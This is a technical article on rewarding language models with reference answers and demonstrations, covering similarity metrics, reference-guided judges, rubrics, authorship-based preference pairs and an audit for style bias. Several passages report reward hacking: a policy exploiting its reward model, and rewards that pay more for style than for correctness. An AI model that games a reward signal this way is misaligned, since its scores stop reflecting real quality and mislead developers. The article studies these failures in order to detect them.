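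A later comparison was less favourable to BLEU training. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes models trained to plan before answering, with a reward model scoring their answers. On four chat and writing benchmarks, these models averaged 30.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for Llama, while the published BLEU-trained versions of the same base models averaged 19.7 and 11.6. The BLEU-trained Qwen was ahead on one benchmark. The models also differed in training data and planning, so the gap can't be attributed to BLEU alone, but it does suggest that matching one reward model's results is a modest achievement.

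### Guiding a judge with the reference

A model judge can use a reference answer without counting shared words. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of instructing a judge to do this. Eleven open models judged pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4o supplied most of the references.

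Judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time when the prompt presented the reference as an example of a successful answer and included an instruction to check facts against it. Agreement was 77.7% when the instruction was to choose the answer more similar to the reference, and 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt without a reference. It was only 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that included a reference but little advice on using it.

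Most of the benefit therefore came from clearly telling the judge to rely on the reference, and choosing by similarity to the reference was only slightly worse. The two prompts overlap, because the first also tells the judge to check how closely an answer matches the reference and discourages content that goes beyond it. Weak judges benefited most. Agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

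The choice of prompt matters more when the reference is no better than the judge. Without a reference, GPT-4o judged with 86.8% accuracy. With references it had written itself, its accuracy fell to 84.6% under the similarity prompt but rose to 87.6% under the prompt that used the reference as a guide. A strong judge probably loses accuracy when it has to put resemblance to its own answer above its own assessment.

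Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training. They first fine-tuned two models on DeepSeek-V3's answers to about 60,000 prompts. Each model then wrote five new answers to every prompt and compared all ten pairs, with or without the reference in view. The best and worst answers became a preference pair, so the reference was never the chosen response. Each model then trained on its preference pairs with DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model.

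Other runs chose the pairs with a trained reward model called ArmoRM or with one of two similarity scores, ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE counts shared words and word pairs, much as BLEU does, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from another GPT-4 model.

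| How the pairs were chosen | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs (fine-tuned on references only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model's own judgement, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model's own judgement, guided by the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
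| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Rewarding similarity scores improved both models, but less than rewarding the models' own judgements did, even when they judged without a reference. Giving them the reference as a guide added another 2 to 6 points and made the result about as good as with ArmoRM. No run used BLEU or the similarity prompt, so the table doesn't show how a judge that looks only for resemblance would perform as a reward.

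These results seem less favourable to matching than those of Chang and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues' models had already imitated the references before the pairs were made, so they had less left to learn from a similarity score. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that Chang and colleagues had fine-tuned before training on BLEU, also gained only about three points.

Matching can fail even where there is a single right answer. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model has to reconstruct a text from another model's internal representation of it. After training on pairs chosen by BERTScore, BERTScore was almost unchanged and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the text's gist and detail. Training on pairs chosen by a judge for gist or detail improved both but lowered BERTScore. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) still uses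 BERTScore against a reference answer to reward open-ended replies.

### When the policy becomes better than its references

DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the reference answers, scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so Shi and colleagues' policies were still learning from a stronger model. Once a policy's answers are better than its references, a pure matching reward can fall as the answers improve further.

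The case for rewarding matches to a reference is that an open-ended task has no fixed scale of quality. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which uses a reward model that scores outputs against references, calls closeness to a reference "the natural notion of quality" for such tasks. That is reasonable when the reference is about as good as an answer can be. But *VCap* (2026), on describing images and videos, points out that if the reward is closeness to a reference, the highest-scoring caption contains exactly the facts in the reference, including any false ones.

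Suppose a reference contains six facts, and the reward is an F1 score that combines the share of the answer's facts found in the reference with the share of the reference's facts found in the answer. An answer that gives all six and adds four other true facts scores 0.75, while one that gives only the six scores 1. If one of the six is false, an answer that gives only the other five scores 0.91. The policy therefore gets a higher reward by omitting true facts that aren't in the reference and by repeating the reference's mistake.

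This limit applies to the best answer for each prompt, and the policy can still outperform the model that wrote its references. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on references by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 41.9 on Chang and colleagues' benchmarks, compared with 40.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy already had abilities that its references lacked. Errors that vary between references may also partly cancel out in training, though shared errors won't.

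Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. They collected human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and used it for reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references.

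The trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their lead. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

As the models improved, ROUGE stopped being useful. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated the references, but on about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the model trained with human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues also generated many summaries of each post and selected the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model. Heavy training against an early version of the reward model also eventually made the summaries worse.

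*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had already reported a similar conflict for news. Five people who read summaries of 30 articles rated one existing system significantly lower than another, even though it had higher ROUGE scores. The researchers attribute this to length, because longer summaries tended to score higher on ROUGE but contained redundant sentences that readers disliked.

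To avoid penalising answers that are better than the reference, a developer can reward the policy for beating it instead of matching it. But the reference has to be of the right standard. *Writing-RL* (2025) describes training a model for long-form writing with a judge that compares each text with a reference. When the references were weak, the policy soon beat them nearly every time, and the reward could no longer distinguish good texts from better ones. With the best references, the policy won so rarely at first that training became unstable. References therefore need to become harder to beat as the policy improves.

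Rewarding a model for beating a reference can also delay reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for emotional conversations, compares using a reward model's raw score as the reward with using its estimate of the probability that a response is better than a fixed reference. The policy began to exploit the raw score after about 3,000 samples and the probability after about 4,000. If the reward model calculates the probability in the usual way, from the difference between two scores, the comparison limits how much extra reward an extreme score can bring but doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher. That limit may be enough to explain the delay.

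### Turning references into rubrics

Another way to avoid paying for the reference's wording is to extract what a good answer must contain and discard the text. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read each prompt with its reference answer and write a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually seven or eight. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the reward, a judge checks the criteria separately and the score is

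reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. In the reference answer, the full dose is calculated as 780 units, but the recommended dose is about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The prompt's rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer can meet all of these criteria in any wording.

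The rubric still favours some of the reference's presentation. Two of the important criteria are showing the calculation step by step and stating the patient's weight and blood values. A short answer that uses the formula, recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but omits those details and the optional comment, would score 3.6/5.3, or 0.68. An answer that recommends the full 780 units and meets only the criteria for the formula and the patient's values would score 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. That seems too high for dangerous advice, so a developer may want some criteria to override the rest.

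Gunjal and colleagues compared training methods on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics written by doctors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs in the table used the single overall score.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score without a reference | 23.9% |
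| Judge's score against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference was most useful as a source of criteria, less useful as a text to compare answers with, and much less useful as a text to imitate. The same kind of rubric scored almost four points lower when it was written without the reference. The test favours rubrics, because HealthBench scores answers with them. In the main experiments, which trained on other medical and scientific prompts, rubrics had only a small lead over a judge that compared answers with the reference.

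None of these scores measures whether the policy stopped copying the style of the references. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) builds similar yes-or-no criteria from an answer that the model itself has put together, and justifies them partly on the grounds that they reward content instead of style. Such criteria probably do avoid rewarding particular sentence structures and word choices, but the model that writes the rubric can introduce its own biases. For one chemistry question, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, yet one of the rubric's seven criteria gives credit for additional examples or further explanation. A policy trained on such criteria may learn to write longer answers even when the reference is short.

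A reward can also score style separately from content. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended writing in which a language model extracts separate content and style features from the reference, and fixed rules then check each answer for them. This still rewards the reference's style, but the developer can see how much of the reward comes from style and could reduce or remove that part.

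## Preference data built from demonstrations

Many developers turn demonstrations directly into preference pairs by assuming that a demonstration is better than whatever the policy writes. This lets them avoid deciding what makes an answer good, which they would have to do to write a rubric. The labels then depend on who wrote each response, so a reward model trained on them can learn to recognise the author instead of judging the answer.

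### Common recipes

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, in which a fine-tuned model writes a new answer to each prompt in its own training set. Training with a loss very similar to DPO's then makes the demonstration more probable relative to that answer. The updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round.

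*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. Its method, DITTO, ranks the demonstrations above everything the model writes, and outputs from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. In 70% of the training pairs, a demonstration ranks above an output from the current version. In 20% it ranks above an older output, and in the remaining 10% a newer output ranks above an older one.

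Another method is to label a stronger model's answer as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a public Intel dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones. Developers can also make the rejected text by damaging the chosen text, for example by deleting words or asking a language model to spoil the ending of a story.

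### What the reward model learns

A reward model usually learns from pairs by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is its score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). σ(r(a) − r(b)) is then the model's estimate of the probability that a, rather than b, is the chosen text.

Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen text comes from the demonstrator's distribution p_D and the rejected one, independently, from the model's distribution p_M. Take any two texts a and b. They appear as a pair with a chosen with probability p_D(a) × p_M(b), and with b chosen with probability p_D(b) × p_M(a). The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of these pairs in which a is chosen. That requires

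r(a) − r(b) = log [p_D(a) p_M(b) / (p_D(b) p_M(a))]

= log(p_D(a)/p_M(a)) − log(p_D(b)/p_M(b))

This holds for every pair of texts at once if

r(y) = log(p_D(y)/p_M(y)) + a constant

The formula gives a response a high score if the demonstrator would write it more often than the model would, for whatever reason, and it has no term for quality.

In an invented example, a turn of phrase appears in 60% of demonstrations and 20% of the model's outputs. The answer is correct in 90% of demonstrations and 80% of outputs, and the phrase is no more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. The table shows the reward for each kind of response, with the constant set to zero.

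| Response | Share of demonstrations | Share of model outputs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, correct | 54% | 16% | 1.22 |
| Phrase, wrong | 6% | 4% | 0.41 |
| No phrase, correct | 36% | 64% | −0.58 |
| No phrase, wrong | 4% | 16% | −1.39 |

Using the phrase adds log 6, or 1.79, to the reward, and being correct adds log 2.25, or 0.81. A wrong answer with the phrase therefore scores higher than a correct answer without it.

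Small habits add up in the same way. A habit found in 55% of demonstrations and 48% of outputs is worth only 0.28, but ten such independent habits are together worth 2.8, more than three times as much as being correct. Something the model almost never writes is worth far more. If the phrase appeared in only 0.1% of the model's outputs, it would be worth 7.3.

A policy trained on this reward with a KL penalty of weight β ends up, at the optimum, with

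π*(y) ∝ p_M(y) × (p_D(y)/p_M(y))^(1/β)

This comes from putting the reward into the earlier formula for the optimised policy. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for SPIN.

| β | Outputs with the phrase | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 38% | 86% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

At β = 1 the policy copies the demonstrator exactly. At lower values, it exaggerates every difference between the demonstrator and the starting model, good or bad. At β = 0.5 it uses the phrase far more than the demonstrator does, though it is also correct more often. At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO runs, the ideal policy would leave out the phrase about once in 15 million responses.

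The outcome is worse when the model is already better than the demonstrator. If the model is correct 95% of the time and the demonstrator 90%, a correct answer receives a reward 0.75 lower than an incorrect one. At β = 0.5, the policy would then fall to 81% correct, below both the original model and the demonstrator.

These figures assume that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any ratio, and that the policy reaches the optimum. Real runs stop long before the optimum, which limits the exaggeration. But limited training can also make the reward less sensible, because the reward model may learn little beyond phrasing, which is usually easier to detect than mistakes. The formula also assumes that either author could have written any of the texts. If only one of them could have written some texts, the ratio is infinite, and the reward model can keep lowering its loss by pushing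 the scores further apart.

### When copying the author is a gain

If the demonstrator is better than the model, copying the demonstrator improves the model, even if it also picks up some verbal habits. Supervised fine-tuning also aims to copy the demonstrator, since its loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals p_D. Training on preference pairs can even make the model more accurate than the demonstrator, as in the example.

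SPIN's results support this. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues, and made pairs from 50,000 of the prompts. After four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set added less than one point. Although Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human, OpenAI's models generated them, so the model was learning from a stronger one.

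One published example shows how hard it is to distinguish improvement from imitation. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The demonstration begins "I don't have access to current data" and then mentions buses. After a round of training, the model began its answer with "I do not have access to the latest updates" and gave no percentages. It may have learned not to invent statistics, or merely that good answers open with a disclaimer. Its higher score on the truthfulness benchmark suggests it learned more than the disclaimer, but the benchmarks would not detect overuse of a phrase.

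Repeating the process with new rejected answers can also correct an exaggerated habit. If the phrase appears in 90% of the policy's outputs but only 60% of the demonstrations, the next reward penalises it. In the idealised example with β = 1, the policy reaches 60% in one round and stays there. With β = 0.5 it keeps alternating between 90% and 20%, and with a smaller β the swings grow. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a heavier KL penalty makes training more stable as the policy approaches the demonstrations. They also acknowledge that the demonstrations limit how good the policy can become, because the process settles only when the policy's output distribution matches that of the demonstrations.

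In DITTO, imitating the author's style is the goal. Shaikh and colleagues trained models on seven texts from each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles. GPT-4 then judged which of two new texts sounded more like the writer. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, and ordinary fine-tuning won 65%. In a study with 16 people who had supplied their own emails, DITTO won 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning won 56%. GPT-4 without examples won only 27%, and its emails were full of stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well".

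Sampling new rejected texts during training mattered here too. When Shaikh and colleagues sampled all the rejected texts at the start, the win rate in a separate comparison fell from 70% to 57%. These results are encouraging for personal writing assistants, but they also show that this kind of training can pick up an author's style from a handful of demonstrations, which is a risk when the aim is to learn only the author's judgement.

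### When the author is too easy to recognise

Stories by people and by language models are easy to tell apart. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained a reward model for fiction to prefer human stories to model-written ones. Training converged quickly, but on a test of 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, the reward model picked the preferred story less than 30% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model relied on superficial features of the language.

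The reward model must have learned something narrower than a general ability to recognise human writing. For 509 of the prompts, a person had written the preferred story and models had written the others. A reward model that always picked the human-written story on those prompts, and chose at random on the rest, would have scored about 59%. This one may have learned patterns specific to the models or websites in its training data.

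Xia and colleagues then built pairs whose two sides had more in common. Some of these pairs were:

- about 30,000 in which the chosen story is human and the rejected one is a model's rewrite, with the changes limited to something such as the ending;
- about 10,000 in which models wrote both continuations of a human story, but only the model behind the chosen one had seen how the author continued it;
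- about 6,000 in which people wrote both stories, and the chosen one had more readers or upvotes.

They added model-written pairs labelled by other models, bringing the total to about 100,000 pairs. The better of their two new reward models scored 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o as a judge. To test each method, they replaced its pairs with an equal number of pairs in which a larger model's story was chosen over a smaller model's. The score fell to 69.9% without the rewrites, 72.8% without the guided continuations and 73.9% without the readership pairs. The loss per thousand pairs replaced was about the same for all three methods, so the rewrites probably made the largest difference because there were more of them.

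The new reward model still has a bias of the kind the formula predicts. Human writers mix very short and very long sentences more than language models do, and the stories this reward model selected mixed them even more than the preferred stories in the test did. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model treats uneven sentence length as a sign of quality.

Wang and colleagues tested how the source of the responses in preference pairs affects safety. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts and changing only where the responses came from. In one version, a reward model picked the best and worst of the policy's own responses. In others, the rejected response was the policy's own, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the responses people had preferred in the original dataset.

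The policies trained only on their own responses were the hardest to provoke into harmful answers, and those trained on the authorship pairs were the easiest. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected texts by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policies learned stylistic differences instead of safety.

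Part of the gap could have arisen because no judge compared the responses in the authorship pairs, so some of the chosen responses may have been no safer than the rejected ones. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because policies were still less safe when the reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool written by several models than when they were trained on their own responses. Scores on five general benchmarks hardly differed between the versions, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

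*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience at the video company Bilibili, where a team taught a 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests. The team first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses, which made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. It then used refusals that the model itself wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse, and these caused neither problem. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

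Its explanation fits the formula. The human refusals had high perplexity under the model, so p_M was small and the ratio was large. The published example suggests a further cause, which is that the two sets of refusals differed in content as well as authorship. When asked how to create a computer virus, the human writer apologised, said they could not answer "this question for now" and invited another question. The model wrote that it couldn't help with creating viruses. The human text would fit any request, so making it more probable could easily increase refusals of harmless ones.

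### Whether the reference should be the chosen text

All these recipes assume that the demonstration is better. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption for translation. They took 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a widely used multilingual test set, and scored the human references and two systems' translations with learned metrics that need no reference. The table gives averages over five languages paired with English.

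| | COMETKiwi, into English | XCOMET, into English | COMETKiwi, from English | XCOMET, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 94.4 |
| ALMA (13 billion parameters) | 88.3 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 |

Both systems clearly beat the references when translating into English. But the FLORES sentences were originally written in English, and translators produced the versions in other languages. The English "references" are therefore the original text, and the metrics compared them with translated sources.

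In the paper's example, the English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which Xu and colleagues fault for not spelling out the name of Haiti's electoral council. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the sentence means that this was the fifth such council under him. The Chinese version wrongly describes Martelly as being selected for the council, and both systems translated the mistake accurately. A metric that compares translations only with the Chinese source will score the systems' versions above the reference.

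The results for translation from English are a fairer test because the references there are actual translations. The references scored slightly higher than GPT-4's output on average, but GPT-4's version scored higher for 49% of sentences under COMETKiwi and 38% under XCOMET. If the metrics are right, automatically choosing the human reference would mislabel many pairs.

For each sentence, Xu and colleagues instead scored the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's own, then chose the one with the highest average score and rejected the one with the lowest. References supplied only 17% to 27% of the data, depending on the language. They trained ALMA with a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and adds ordinary training on the chosen text. For translation from English on WMT test sets, ALMA's COMETKiwi score rose from 82.7 to 85.7. Standard DPO on the same data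 lowered it to 82.1, and fine-tuning on the chosen texts alone lowered it to 82.4, so the training method mattered as well as the choice of pairs.

These scores are weak evidence because the same metrics were used to pick the training data. Xu and colleagues retrained with pairs chosen using only one metric and found similar gains on the others, but learned metrics share many errors. Their human evaluation is more convincing. On 400 Chinese sentences translated into English, the average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, although only one person rated each sentence.

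They also tried making the rejected translation by deleting and swapping words in the chosen one, but the COMETKiwi score for translation from English reached only 83.1. Both translations had the same author and much the same wording, so authorship can't have been the problem. A rejected text needs to contain mistakes the policy actually makes, and a competent translation model rarely scrambles its words, so learning to avoid that teaches it little.

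### Making the two sides alike

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a stronger model improve the policy's own answer with as few changes as possible. They use the revision as the chosen text and the original as the rejected one. This breaks the assumption that the two texts are independent, but in a way that helps the developer. Any phrase the reviser leaves unchanged appears in both texts, so its contribution to r(chosen) − r(rejected) cancels and the pair provides no training signal about it.

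They compared these pairs with others built from the same 32,000 prompts. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo revised, judged or wrote answers. The chosen and rejected answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens when GPT-4-turbo revised the policy's answer, but only 24% when it wrote its own.

The next table shows the largest change in score during training on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. DPO only widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected texts, and both can become less probable in the process. APO-zero, one of the methods D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, explicitly makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected one less probable.

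| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Fine-tuning on chosen texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the policy's answer | +0.55, +5.05 | +7.65, +5.95 | +0.65, +2.70 |
| Better over worse of the policy's own answers | +4.00, +5.20 | +4.65, +5.35 | +0.65, +4.20 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the policy's | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | +2.45, +5.05 |

The bottom row shows the clearest result. Imitating GPT-4-turbo's answers improved the policy, but training that contrasted those answers with the policy's own made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that contrastive training learns from any difference between the paired answers, and many of the differences here had nothing to do with quality.

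The advantage of minimal revision over judging the policy's own answers is less certain. It was three points on one version of the benchmark but only 0.6 on the other, and the judged answers scored higher on AlpacaEval. These scores also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their results on the test itself, which inflates the scores of every method.

A small revision can still carry the reviser's style. In the published example, GPT-4-turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but it also adds that the restaurants "reflect Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital" and ends by calling the example "notably pertinent". The prompt had asked for more engaging answers as well as correct ones. Policies trained on the revisions with APO-zero wrote answers about 520 characters longer than before. Anyone using this method should ask the reviser to correct errors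 and leave everything else alone, then read a sample of the changes.

The remedies remove different parts of the problem.

| Method | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision of the policy's answer | Most differences in wording | The reviser's style remains in the parts it changes |
| Models write both texts, but only one sees the demonstration | Most signs of human or machine authorship | The help may not produce a better text |
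| A judge picks from the policy's own answers | Differences between authors | The judge has its own biases, and no answer may be good |
| Readers' ratings of two human texts | The difference between human and machine | Popularity may reflect subject or luck |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations without pairs | Exaggeration of the author's habits | The policy still copies those habits |

For most purposes, the safest starting point seems to be judging the policy's own answers with the demonstration as a reference. Shi and colleagues did this for general assistants and matched the results of a trained reward model. This method fails when the policy never produces a good answer, and then a good answer has to come from revision or ordinary fine-tuning.

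A developer can also have one model rewrite both responses in every pair, so that the wording of both comes from the same source. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses this method to check a set of test pairs, and reports that reward models' preferences persisted after the rewriting. Whether rewriting training data in this way helps remains to be tested.

### How far this resembles translationese

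Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such pairs directly in translation. In *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, they trained a reward model to score professional translations, largely from books, above their own system's, then used it for reinforcement learning. In one of the two directions between English and Chinese, people preferred the translations produced after reinforcement learning to those produced before it by 56% to 26% on one test set and by 38% to 32% on another. The evidence for English to French was mixed, since GPT-4's judgments favoured the policy from before reinforcement learning and COMETKiwi's scores favoured the one from after it.

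The training seems to have made some translations less literal. For "running a marathon was a piece of cake for her", the starting model wrote that it was as simple as eating cake, and the new policy used the Chinese idiom 小菜一碟 (literally "a small dish of food").

The reward depends on how the translators differ from the policy. Human translations are more literal than original text, but the policy's were more literal still, so the reward favoured less literal wording. Suppose translators use a literal construction half the time. With β = 0.5, a model that starts out using it 70% of the time would end at 30%, and one that starts at 30% would end at 70%. The same references can therefore push an old system towards natural wording and a modern language model towards translationese.

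Unlike BLEU, a reward model trained on authorship pairs scores an output without a reference, so it rewards the translators' general habits, even in sentences where the translator departed from them.

In both cases, the target is still human translation. Lai and colleagues rewarded Dutch output for resembling human translation, but this did not clearly bring it closer to text originally written in Dutch. Moving a policy in that direction would require preference pairs that rank original text above translations.

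For general assistants, the parallel with translationese is only an analogy. The source text pulls both human and machine translators towards the same literal wording. Nothing similar makes a stronger model open with a disclaimer or a human author vary sentence length. Those habits belong to particular authors and change when the developer changes the author. Translation researchers can also compare a translation with text originally written in the target language. An assistant's answer has no such counterpart, so the developer has to decide which of the demonstrator's habits are worth copying.

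## How to test whether a reward pays for style or for quality

A reward model trained on authorship pairs can seem accurate until someone tests it on texts whose authors it can't tell apart. BLEU, learned metrics and model judges need a similar test, because their scores can rise whether the policy is getting better or picking up a style. An audit can take five steps, from quick automatic checks to human comparison. It needs prompts not used in training, and saved outputs from the starting model, the trained policy and several stages in between. Before auditing a translation system, the developer should check which side of each test pair was written first and which phrases the outputs share with the references.

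### 1. Rescore the outputs against other references

This step changes the references and keeps the metric and the outputs the same. In the two-way tuning experiment, this reversed which system scored higher.

Testing against two new sets of references is more informative than testing against one. The first set should be written in the usual style by other writers, and the second should consist of paraphrases. If the gain from training disappears on the first set, the policy has probably learned the habits of particular writers. If the gain remains on the first set but disappears or reverses on the paraphrases, the policy has probably learned a style that the writers share. A gain on every set is a good sign, though paraphrases can retain some of the original style.

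The new writers have to work independently. Freitag and colleagues split their second set of translations among ten linguists, and the agency banned machine translation and blocked copying from the source text. Freitag and colleagues also shuffled the sentences, so that several linguists worked on each document and no one person's habits ran through it. But a translator who can't see the neighbouring sentences may misread the one they are translating.

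Gains on different sets are hard to compare directly, because one BLEU point is a larger change when scores are around 13 than when they are around 40. The developer should therefore compare each gain with its margin of error, which they can estimate by recalculating the gain on many random resamples of the prompts. The new references should also be about as long as the old ones, unless length is the style being tested.

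A reward model that takes no reference has nothing to swap, so its audit starts with controlled pairs.

### 2. Measure how much style pays for an error

For each prompt, the developer writes the same correct answer twice, once in a plain style and once in the style of the references, then adds the same mistake to a copy of each. The rewards in this table are invented.

| | Correct | With one error |
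|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Reference style | 0.70 | 0.63 |

style gain = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

error cost = 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08

exchange rate = style gain / error cost = 1.25

The reference style raises the reward here by 1.25 times as much as an error lowers it, so a wrong answer in that style (0.63) scores higher than a correct answer in the plain style (0.60). If the starting model was equally likely to write either, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 would make the wrong answer exp(0.03/0.05), or about 1.8, times as likely as the correct one. A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily safe, because two stylistic features together may outweigh an error that neither could outweigh alone.

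The rate depends on the type of mistake, such as a wrong number or a missing clause, so it makes sense to calculate it separately for each. It also varies between prompts. Suppose five prompts have rates of 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 2.0 and 70, the last because the error barely changed the reward. The mean is about 15 and the median is 1. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports medians for a different exchange rate (how much an agent would give up for an environmental benefit) because such ratios are unbounded and skewed. If the text with the error gets the higher reward, the ratio is negative and can't be interpreted as a rate, so the developer should also report how often the wrong answer in the reference style beats the correct plain one.

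In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised it to 4.66. The added clause therefore raised the score by 0.19, 19 times as much as the error lowered it. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be anything from about 9 upwards. This is also only one prompt, chosen as an illustration.

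The four texts must differ only where the developer intends. A model asked to change the style may also add a fact or correct a mistake, so a person should read a sample of the texts. Having the same model rewrite all four versions is also safer.

A style can lower a response's reward as well as raise it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The oldest model usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose.

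Hedged answers also received lower rewards. On questions with known answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Testing only for a bonus for long, confident answers would have revealed the bias against hedging but missed the newer models' penalty for length.

### What benchmarks show about reward models and style

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from controlled pairs of responses to more than 1,300 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response, and produced a concise, a detailed and a formatted version of each. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" when the correct response is more detailed or formatted, "hard" when the incorrect one is, and "normal" when the styles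 match. Guessing would score 50% at each level.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
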